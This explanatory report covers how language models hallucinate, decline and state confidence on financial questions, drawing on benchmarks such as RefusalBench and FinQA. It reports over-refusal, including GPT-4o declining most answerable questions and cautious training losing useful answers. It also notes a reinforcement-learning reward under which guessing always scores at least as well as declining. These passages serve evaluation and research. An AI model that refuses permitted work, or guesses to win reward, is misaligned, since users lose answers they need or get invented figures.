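When a search returns the wrong filing, or the right filing does not contain the figure, the model should say so. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking questions that leading models could answer from supplied text and introducing a defect. The defect might be a missing chief executive's name, revenue stated as both $10 million and $12 million, or a question about a division that does not exist. Other questions were changed to be ambiguous, to require more detail than the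 text contained, or to request an opinion that facts could not settle. Some changes were slight enough that the model should still have answered.

The researchers tested more than 30 models, all now old. With a single document, the best refusal accuracy was 73.0%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. With several documents, the best was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, and models often said that information was missing when the real problem was ambiguity or a lack of detail. Some of the failures were therefore refusals, so the scores are too pessimistic for a user who only needs to avoid false answers.

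A tester also needs questions that the documents do answer, to catch models that decline too often. With a single document, GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Models handled plainly missing information better than any other defect. Business and industry was the hardest subject overall in the multi-document test.

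Financial statements can make missing evidence hard to notice, because they usually contain a number that looks suitable. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a model is asked how much a company's cash flow grew in the fourth quarter compared with a year earlier. The fourth-quarter figure is the full-year total minus the total for the first nine months, but the researchers left out a nine-month report, so the right response is that the information is insufficient. The annual report still has columns for the current and previous years, and a model that uses them will produce a plausible growth rate for the full year and present it as the fourth quarter's.

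A team can build a similar test from its own filings by asking each question twice, once with the page or report that contains the answer and once without it. The team should report how often the model answers when the evidence is missing and how often it declines when the evidence is there.

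## Finding the errors a model is confident about

A team that has measured a model's error rate knows roughly how many of its answers will be wrong, but not which ones. Few teams can check every answer, so they need a way to choose. Hedged answers invite a check, so errors are harder to catch when the model shows no sign of doubt. This may happen when it can recognise a company's name but not recall the figure. Several signals can help to find these errors, but the ones that are easiest to obtain work worst on them.

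### Five signals and what they cost

OpenAI used two of the signals on SimpleQA: the confidence a model states with each answer, and agreement between repeated answers. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model gave to the words and digits it wrote. A low probability inside a figure can mean the model nearly wrote a different number. For a true-or-false verdict, the user shows the model its own answer and compares the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. Someone has to train it on answers already marked right or wrong, so that it learns which patterns tend to accompany errors.

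| Signal | Extra cost per answer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few words | Anyone |
| Token probabilities | None | Users of open models and some commercial services |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Several more answers | Anyone willing to pay for them |
| True-or-false verdict | One more reading of the question, documents and answer | Anyone for the bare verdict, but its probability requires token probabilities |
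| Probe | Almost none, once trained | People who run the model themselves |

Commercial services may not provide token probabilities for the models that people most want to use. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that they are unavailable for reasoning models. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer obtained the probabilities by switching reasoning off, which makes the model less capable. Long reasoning also makes it expensive to collect repeated answers, since the model may write thousands of words each time.

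### Ranking and calibration

A signal is useful for choosing which answers to check only if it gives wrong answers lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If it is right 70% of the time and always says 70%, its calibration is perfect, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

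Calibration is also the easier of the two to repair. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model gave its answer a probability above 99% on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. Rescaling the probabilities with one adjustable number removed most of the calibration error. This also worked on another model, Jais, but Jais's AUROC was still only 0.58 to 0.60. Its rescaled confidence was close to its average accuracy on almost every question.

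### Confident errors on company filings

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) used FinQA and TAT-QA, the two tests that supply short excerpts from filings, to compare all of these signals except stated confidence. It drew about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA, whose questions are shorter and involve less calculation. Three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters answered them, reasoning step by step before giving a number.

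To measure confidence, Wang had the models answer a question eight more times with some randomness. An answer counted as confident only if all eight repeats matched it. To save computing time, Wang repeated every question that a model got wrong but only a sample of those it got right, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

A program graded the answers, accepting any number within 2% of the answer key. It also accepted numbers that matched after multiplying or dividing by 100 or 1,000, because filings mix percentages with decimals and thousands with millions. An answer of 12% would match a key of 0.12, but −12% would not. About 60% of the right answers on FinQA needed such a conversion, nearly always because the key used a decimal and the model used a percentage. The rule could also accept an answer that mistakenly confused thousands with millions. When Wang counted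 all such doubtful matches as errors, the main FinQA results still held. Wang estimates that 4 to 6% of the grades are wrong.

The table shows the results on FinQA. The last two columns cover only confident answers. "Cheap signal" means token probabilities or the true-or-false verdict, whichever did better.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident answers | Wrong among confident answers | AUROC, best cheap signal | AUROC, probe |
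|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 72% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Between 15 and 23% of the answers on which all eight repeats agreed were wrong, so unanimous agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Across both datasets, the probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77 on confident answers, against 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal that takes little compute. The probes' advantage is well established on FinQA. On TAT-QA, the comparison included only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and for two of the three models the difference could be due to chance.

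An AUROC of 0.77 is also less impressive than it looks. Wang trained a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen with random parameters, and the probe still reached 0.625 by using surface features of the text. The gain from what the real model has learned is therefore better measured from about 0.63 than from 0.5. A probe that read the internal state before the model began to answer also reached 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers, so part of what the probes detect may be that a question is hard.

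The probes helped most with calculation errors, in which the model had the right inputs but reported a wrong result. These made up 38 to 53% of the confident errors on FinQA. The probes' AUROC on them was 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for a classifier that combined all the signals that take little compute. This gap makes sense if a model that has misunderstood a formula applies it the same way every time. The probes' advantage was smaller when the model had missed a needed value, for example by reading the wrong line or year. Wang did not test a program that redoes the arithmetic in the model's working. Such a program would need no access to the model's internal state and could catch arithmetic slips, but not a wrong choice of formula.

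Agreement between repeated answers was the best signal for Llama, whose answers often varied when it was wrong. It was a poor signal for Qwen, which tended to repeat its mistakes. Over all FinQA answers, agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 for Llama and 0.65 for Qwen, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 for the probe.

### What a review would catch

Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 questions like those in FinQA, and a team has time to check 200 of the answers. At an accuracy of 69.9%, about 301 answers are wrong. The table applies the catch rates Wang measured and assumes that the team recognises every error in the answers it checks.

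| How the team picks the 200 answers | Errors caught | Errors left | Share wrong among the 800 unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 241 | 30% |
| True-or-false verdict | 111 | 190 | 24% |
| Cheap signals combined | 114 | 187 | 23% |
| Probe | 135 | 166 | 21% |

The probe makes good use of the reviewer's time, since about two thirds of the answers it selects are wrong. But checking those answers catches only 45% of the errors, so the team still cannot rely on the unchecked answers. Checking 300 answers would catch 58% of the errors, but about 126 of the other 700 answers (18%) would still be wrong.

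Confident errors are harder to catch. The 1,000 answers would contain about 186 of them, and checking 200 answers would catch about 74 with the probe and 43 with the true-or-false verdict. For Llama, the probe and the combined low-compute signals each caught 38% of all errors, so a team using that model would gain little from a probe unless it mainly cared about confident errors.

### Moving a detector to another task

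A probe trained on one of Wang's datasets lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when tested on the other, where it usually did worse than the signals that need no training. This happened even though both datasets consist of numerical questions about company reports, so a team should not expect a probe trained on published finance questions to work as well on the team's own questions.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found a larger loss across fields. They trained classifiers on individual neurons in five small models, using general, legal, financial, scientific, moral and programming questions. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifiers were tested in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. However, the tasks differed as much as the fields did, since the finance task was to judge whether a news sentence was positive or negative, while the general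 one was trivia. The study is good evidence that detectors can lose accuracy when moved to a new field, but it cannot separate the effect of finance from the effect of a new kind of question.

Training a probe on several kinds of example may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 transferred well between five types of true and false statement but failed on sycophantic lies, where a model says what the user wants to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each.

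Even a signal that ranks answers well needs a new cut-off when the error rate changes. *HalluScan* (2026) set thresholds on questions that models nearly always got wrong and applied them to questions that models nearly always got right, where they performed very badly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a component that decides whether to show an answer from Qwen3-14B. On trivia questions like those used to train the component, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of factual questions, 43% of the answers shown were wrong, and the system would have scored better under the researchers' scoring if it had shown none.

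### Checking a closed model with an open one

Most teams use commercial models, whose internal state they cannot see. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) avoid this problem by giving the documents, the question and the finished answer to a separate open model. The open model writes nothing itself, and a probe uses its internal state to estimate the probability that the documents do not support part of the answer.

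The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses in which people had marked unsupported passages. On new responses from six models, its AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer. Each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. Asking the same observers whether the answer was unsupported gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73, so their internal states held information that their verdicts did not reflect.

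The test covered question answering, summaries and descriptions of data, but not finance specifically. The probe's probabilities were fairly accurate when about 35% of responses contained unsupported material, as in the full test set, and less accurate at other rates. The usual 50% cut-off worked poorly for the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of responses. The probe is meant to detect statements that the documents do not support, and the results do not show whether it would detect a growth rate calculated with the wrong formula. A finance team would need to test it on such errors before relying on it.

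### Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure

A developer can train a model to withhold doubtful answers instead of sending them to a reviewer. This normally requires a set of questions with known answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used the model's own token probabilities instead. For each of six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to keep its own answers to the rest.

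On 700 new trivia questions, the method did about as well as training with known answers. After retraining, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered only 38% of the questions, but its error rate on those it answered was 16.4%, down from 44.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model would get 555 right and 445 wrong if it answered them all, while the retrained one would get about 318 right and 62 wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

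The method has two weaknesses that matter for specialised fields. Hallucination rates were two to three times as high for the least popular quarter of subjects as for the most popular, at 89% and 32% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The second weakness is that 36% of all items received wrong answers that were too confident for the method to flag. That figure must come from a looser setting than the main comparison, where the models declined to answer so often that wrong answers made up at most about 7% of all items. The training cannot correct a confident error, because it teaches the model to keep every answer that scores well.

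Allowing a model to express doubt takes much less work than training it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied closed-book trivia questions that two models had answered wrongly. They repeated each question with different wordings and settings. For 36% of the questions, the models were wrong every time and never expressed doubt. When some of the prompts invited the models to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%. The drop overstates the effect of the invitation, because a question left the group if the model expressed doubt even once. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining errors, and those that used the model's internal state did best on them.

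For most of the other questions, at least one wording produced the right answer, so a user can try rewording a question instead of just repeating it. But even among the questions that a model could sometimes get right, it typically did so for only 13 to 17% of the wordings. If the answers differ, it is therefore safer to look the fact up than to take the most common answer.

### Medical questions without a right option

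Medicine is a useful comparison because the same test can show how a model's confidence changes when no good answer is available. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 got 82.8% right with an average stated confidence of 80.9%, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 49.8% right with a confidence of 98.7%. Warning the models that clinical details might be missing changed their confidence very little.

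The researchers then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for only 19.2% of the questions, half as often as the older GPT-4o. However, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69.1%, while GPT-4o's was still 86.3%. GPT-5 was wrong with at least 80% confidence in 18.6% of its responses, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A hospital that sent every answer below 80% confidence to a doctor would therefore miss fewer errors with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 declined to answer less often.

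The new option was not quite accurate, because the question still contained the same clinical information and lacked only the right choice. A model that worked out the right diagnosis and then picked the closest remaining option would count as hallucinating. An option such as "none of these" would have made the test fairer.

### Calibration in the largest models

Some large models can state their confidence about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated a Brier score for each, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and the one human tester scored 0.105. Five models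 did worse than random guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from books and facts that nobody could look up, so the scores do not show how calibration varies between professional fields.

How overconfident a model is seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of questions right. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death to within a given number of years. With a margin of only one year, they stated 34.2% confidence when the true chance of being right was 9.6%. If company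 figures follow this pattern, models will overstate their confidence most on obscure figures, where they are least accurate.

Much newer models can still be badly overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

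None of these studies compares calibration in finance, law and medicine for the largest current models. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with tests of six open reasoning models of 4 to 33 billion parameters. Stated confidence had the worst calibration of the methods compared, with an average error of about 28 percentage points. The best method at ranking answers, a classifier that read the full text of the reasoning, had an AUROC of only 0.672. Nearly every method was poorly calibrated on medical exam questions, while calibration on FinQA was moderate and varied more by method.

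Other findings on specialised subjects are mixed. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared models from Ministral 3B to GPT-4.1. Accuracy fell as questions became more specialised, but the models' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Llama adapted to medicine was more overconfident about medical jargon than the general version. When models in *FinVerBench* (2026) checked financial statements for errors, some raised no false alarms and others flagged nearly every correct statement.

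Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Wang's probes had one of their largest advantages on calculation errors, which stronger models make less often. A stronger model's stated confidence may also be more informative, leaving less for a probe to add. Wang switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length. However, the probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* transferred in much the same way on an 8-billion-parameter Llama as on the 70-billion-parameter one, which suggests that probes on larger models still need to be trained on examples similar to those they are used on.

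A team that uses a commercial model can measure how useful its stated confidence is by asking for a percentage with every answer in the team's own test. The team should compare these percentages with accuracy separately for large and small companies. If answers with at least 90% stated confidence are right 95% of the time for large companies but only 60% of the time for small ones, the team needs a different confidence cut-off for each group. If answers given with 95% confidence are no more accurate than those given with 70%, the percentage doesn't help the team choose which answers to check.

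## Deciding whether to train a model further on the field

A team that finds too many errors may want to train the model further on finance or buy a model already trained that way. Such training can improve a model's style and its scores on finance tasks, but in several experiments it also made models produce more made-up facts and figures. The choice therefore depends on which fault the team needs to correct.

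Further training takes three main forms. In continued pre-training, the model learns to predict more text from the field, such as filings and news. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses to requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### What finance training improves

Supporters of further training argue that general models need it because finance has its own terminology, requires exact calculation and allows few factual errors. The best-known early attempt was a model that the data company Bloomberg built from scratch. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), 51% of the model's training text was financial, although company filings made up only 2%. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that the model averaged 62.5 on public finance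 tasks, compared with 51.9 to 54.4 for three general models of the time. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training it cost $2.67 million and notes that such a model quickly goes out of date.

Later attempts usually started from an existing general model and had mixed results. Yang, Xu and Qi (2024) write in *Financial Knowledge Large Language Model* that further training on financial text had fallen short of expectations and sometimes lowered performance.

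A more recent attempt, *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), did better. The team collected public finance questions and had a much larger model write out the reasoning for those that lacked it. After discarding answers that failed a check, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general model, on the remaining 318,000 examples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 12,000 of the harder examples, all with short answers. The table shows average scores on nine finance tests. All these models are now at least several months old.

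| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 (7B) | Finance | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 68.0 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | Finance | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 71.5 |
| ODA-Fin-8B, after fine-tuning | Finance, built on Qwen3-8B | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | General, half the size | 72.5 |
| ODA-Fin-8B, after reinforcement learning | Finance, built on Qwen3-8B | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | General, four times the size | 74.7 |
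| GPT-5 mini | General | 77.1 |

The whole process raised Qwen3-8B's average by 3.1 points, bringing it level with a general model four times its size. The largest gain was 9.7 points, on a test of practical tasks such as checking compliance. Scores on the three calculation tests rose by only 1.1 to 2.2 points, and the score on FinEval, which mainly tests knowledge, fell slightly. Part of the gain may come from reasoning before answering rather than from the financial content of the training. The new model reasons before it answers, while Cao and colleagues list Qwen3-8B among the models without reasoning. A general reasoning model half its size had already reached 72.5.

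Fin-R1 scored below a general model of the same size. Most of the gap comes from one test, on classifying news sentences as positive or negative, but Fin-R1 would still be a point behind without it. A model labelled as a finance model therefore won't necessarily score better on finance tests.

None of these scores shows whether a model guesses more after training, because all nine tests measure accuracy or something close to it. The reward that Cao and colleagues used in reinforcement learning even favours guessing:

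reward = format score × outcome

The outcome score is 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for anything else. If the format is perfect, a guess with probability p of being right scores 0.5 + 0.5p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.5. The researchers chose partial credit to give the model some reward early in training, but it also means that declining to answer never scores higher than guessing. Other finance models have similar incentives. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Fin-o1's reward combines accuracy, format and logical consistency, with a bonus for long reasoning that reaches the right answer.

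Reinforcement learning may also add little to a model's knowledge. In *QuantEval* (2026), fine-tuning DianJin-R1-7B on more finance examples improved its knowledge and its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning further but slightly lowered its score on knowledge questions.

### Invented figures after finance training

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether finance training makes a model invent numbers. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general model, on different mixes of examples. The first mix had 1,000 examples of financial language, such as summaries and lists of risk factors. The second added 500 questions about finance concepts and 2,000 calculations.

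Each model then summarised 240 short passages, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real 10-K filings. Half of the passages contained amounts, such as revenue in dollars. The other half contained none, though some had percentages. A program looked for three kinds of invention:

- **Overt:** an amount with a currency that the passage does not support, such as "USD 1.3 billion".
- **Without a currency:** an unsupported quantity such as "3.3 billion".
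- **Implied:** an unsupported claim about a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels", or an unsupported percentage.

| Training | Examples | Overt | Without a currency | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial language | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial language, larger set | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Language, concepts and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

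The abstract gives 98% for overt invention after the full mix, but the detailed results give 90.8%. Nearly all of the original model's overt cases were false alarms, in which the model had correctly copied an amount from a filing. The program was much less reliable on the other two kinds. Two people checked a sample of the results and found that the program had missed nearly half of the inventions of each kind. It also flagged many of the original model's faithful paraphrases as implied claims, so the last column is weak evidence of which model was better.

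The clearest result comes from the summaries of passages without amounts. The original model invented an amount in 0.8% of these summaries, compared with 96.7% for the model trained on financial language and 90.0% for the one trained on the full mix. One passage reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The model trained on financial language reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million.

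Many of the invented figures recurred in summaries of unrelated passages. The model trained on financial language put "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the model trained on the full mix put "USD 1011 million" in 50% of its summaries. The original model produced neither figure. Li and Liu conclude that the trained models had memorised a standard financial summary with slots for revenue, growth and cash flow, and filled them in whatever the passage contained. They did not trace the figures to particular training examples. If the synthetic examples all followed a few patterns, more varied ones might have done less harm.

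The same training did improve some other tasks. On a five-point scale, scores rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for risk factors, but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summaries. Each task was scored on only ten examples. A copy of the model trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 sums right to within 1%, while the original model got none right. Improving arithmetic is therefore a separate goal from reducing invented figures.

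The evidence that calculation examples made invention worse is weaker. The full mix was 3.5 times as large as the first one, so the extra volume could have caused the increase. To check, Li and Liu trained another copy on 3,500 examples of financial language alone. Its overt rate was 64.6%, lower than with 1,000 examples, which suggests that volume was not the cause. But on synthetic passages this model tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures. The 64.6% is therefore probably too low, and the 26-point gap between it and the full mix is probably too large.

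The increase also depends on the type of passage. When the concepts and calculations were added, the number of summaries with overt inventions rose from 47 to 76 out of 80 on synthetic passages with amounts, but fell from 72 to 62 out of 80 on the real filings. The evidence for these models therefore strongly supports the jump from almost no summaries with invented amounts to a large majority, but not the claim that calculation examples do harm.

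A larger model might keep more of its original tendency not to invent figures, and one trained on hundreds of thousands of checked examples, as ODA-Fin was, might behave differently. The study also covers only summaries. Still, many teams fine-tune small models on a few thousand examples, and the study gives them good reason to check for invented figures first.

### When fine-tuning adds new facts

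A team might also fine-tune a model to teach it facts, such as the team's product names or the figures in clients' accounts. Porwal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B, a very old model, and 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The trained model got about 80% of the test questions right, but those questions closely resembled the training ones.

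The researchers then tested 39 names of functions and parameters from the library. For 23 of them, such as "cancel_job", a reader could guess the purpose from the name. The model correctly described 20 of these, but only 3 of the 16 with less obvious names. When asked which function would do a given task, it named 9 of the 20 it had described correctly and none of the 3. The reported 0% retrieval for less obvious names is therefore based on only three names. The description score of 3 out of 16 is better evidence that the model had mostly inferred meanings from names. A finance model might similarly explain "net interest margin" well but fail on a bank's internal code for a product.

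Teaching new facts can also damage old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a Google model, PaLM 2-S, each question many times with different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and then fine-tuned it on different mixes of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly according to this equation:

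accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the examples are known and half unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones. If training continues until the model has learned everything, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

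The damage was greatest when every training example contained a fact that was new to the model. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% if training stopped at the best point and 55.8% if it continued to the end. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the new facts from the training set.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. The model may learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, or the new facts may disturb old ones that are stored similarly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour the second explanation. They trained a small Qwen model to say which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After training on a million invented places,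 the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented names looked real, but by no more than 4 when they were codes. A general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases. Many banks and funds have similar names, so finance could be prone to this interference, but the experiment did not test companies.

The mix of new and known facts within each type matters as well as the number of new facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found more harm when all the training examples of one type of fact, such as universities, were new than when the same number of new facts were mixed with known ones of that type. A training set in which all the lease figures are new could therefore be riskier than its overall share of new facts suggests.

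### Why training for style can weaken abstention

Suppose a team writes 1,000 example summaries to train a model, and each includes a revenue figure. The examples teach the model a professional tone, but they also teach it to include a revenue figure. If the figure is in neither the passage nor the model's memory, the model can match the example only by memorising the number or making one up. It won't learn when to leave the figure out unless some of the examples do so.

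In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this explanation on general conversations. They split each example response into separate claims and asked the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, five questions about each claim. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. They then made three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed mainly in how many of the factual claims in the answers were known. After training, they asked each model to write 500 short biographies.

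| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge declined often. This is strong evidence, for one small model, that training on answers full of unfamiliar facts can cancel the effect of training on refusals. It need not contradict Kaplan and colleagues, who measured errors on facts that a model had known before. Training could damage a model's recall of those facts and also encourage it to guess about others.

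Making a model more cautious can also lead it to withhold useful answers. In the researchers' main comparison, removing unknown claims from the training answers raised the share of supported claims in the biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model declined about half of the biography requests, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. On one set of questions about real and invented things, the model declined 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.7%, but a larger share of its refusals were unnecessary.

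Other training designs try to limit the damage in different ways:

- **Replace unknown answers with "I don't know".** When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 57% after ordinary fine-tuning, while its right answers fell from 43% to 36%.
- **Keep the model close to an earlier copy of itself.** Kaplan and colleagues penalised changes in its predicted words as it learned new facts. It learned almost as many of them, and its accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15.
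- **Train only part of the network.** When they changed only the attention layers, which pass information between words, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and forgot little.
- **End with familiar material.** Dang and colleagues added a small number of known facts late in training, which repaired much of the damage.
- **Choose or discount examples.** *PRISM* (2026) describes NOVA, which filters out examples that the model is unfamiliar with, and SEAL, which lets the model reject parts of an example that do not match its knowledge.

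None of these is a complete safeguard. Li and Liu also trained only the attention layers, and their models still filled summaries with memorised figures. Training only part of the network may protect old facts without teaching the model to leave a figure out.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The earlier tests help identify the fault. If a model fails from memory but succeeds when given the right page, it lacks the fact. If it still fails with the page, it has misread the document or misunderstood an accounting term. The table lists the remedies in a reasonable order to try them.

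| Fault | First remedy | Another model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Retrieval from current filings | May know more, but not the latest figures | Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts |
| Misread documents | State the unit, period and formula in the request | Often the next thing to try | Worked examples may help a little |
| Wrong format | Give clear instructions and a sample response | Helps if the first model ignores instructions | The strongest case for fine-tuning |
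| Guessing | Allow "I don't know" and state a confidence threshold | Models differ widely | Only with examples of when to decline |

When a model lacks facts, retrieval lets a team add a new filing on the day it appears and remove one that the company has corrected. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or continued pre-training better than fine-tuning for adding knowledge. Continued pre-training needs many varied statements of each fact, and the model starts to go out of date as soon as training ends. It makes most sense when the knowledge changes slowly, like the terminology of a small insurance market, and the organisation has a lot of text.

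Errors from misreading documents are harder to fix by training. ODA-Fin was trained on 318,000 examples and made small gains on calculation tests, while switching to a newer general model may improve results more without training. On Vals AI's finance test, several cheap general models did better than more expensive ones, so it is worth trying a few.

Format is a better reason to fine-tune. A bank that needs thousands of credit notes in its own layout can show the model good examples, and a wrong heading is easy to detect. Li and Liu's results suggest that the examples should include notes with missing figures, where the right response is to write "not disclosed", and that the figures should vary so that the model cannot learn a standard one.

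If guessing is the main problem, ordinary finance training is the wrong remedy and may make the guessing worse. A team could instead choose a model that declines more readily, or train with examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions. The team also needs to count how many right answers it loses when the model declines more often.

### A test to run before and after training

A buyer should compare the trained model with the general model it came from, using the same material, instructions and settings for both. If the seller will not name the original model, the next best comparison is a current general model of similar cost. The test needs five sets of material, none of which appeared in the training examples.

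| Material | What to count | Warning sign after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passages from real filings, with all amounts removed | Summaries that contain an amount | Any clear rise |
| The same passages with their amounts | Amounts that are wrong or missing | More changed figures, or fewer figures overall |
| 200 closed-book questions that the original model answers reliably | Wrong answers and refusals | Loss of facts it used to know |
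| 100 unanswerable questions, each with a similar answerable one | Answers to the first kind and refusals of the second | More guessing, or refusal of nearly everything |
| Samples of the work that the training is for | Errors in content, and separately in format | Better format but no better content |

Some of the passages without amounts should keep their percentages, since a model may respond to "up 142%" by inventing a revenue figure. The request should be ordinary, such as "Summarise this for an investor", because a warning against invented figures would hide the fault. If users will always see such a warning, the buyer can run the test with and without it.

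To find memorised figures, the buyer can list every amount in the summaries and sort the list. A figure that appears in summaries of several unrelated companies, but not in their filings, is almost certainly memorised. Someone should also read the cases that a program flags, because Li and Liu's program wrongly flagged correctly copied amounts as invented.

For the closed-book questions, the buyer should select those that the original model gets right in several attempts, then test it on them again alongside the trained model. Some answers will change by chance, even without further training. If the original model misses 4 of the 200 questions and the trained one misses 24, training has probably removed about 10% of the facts the model could recall.

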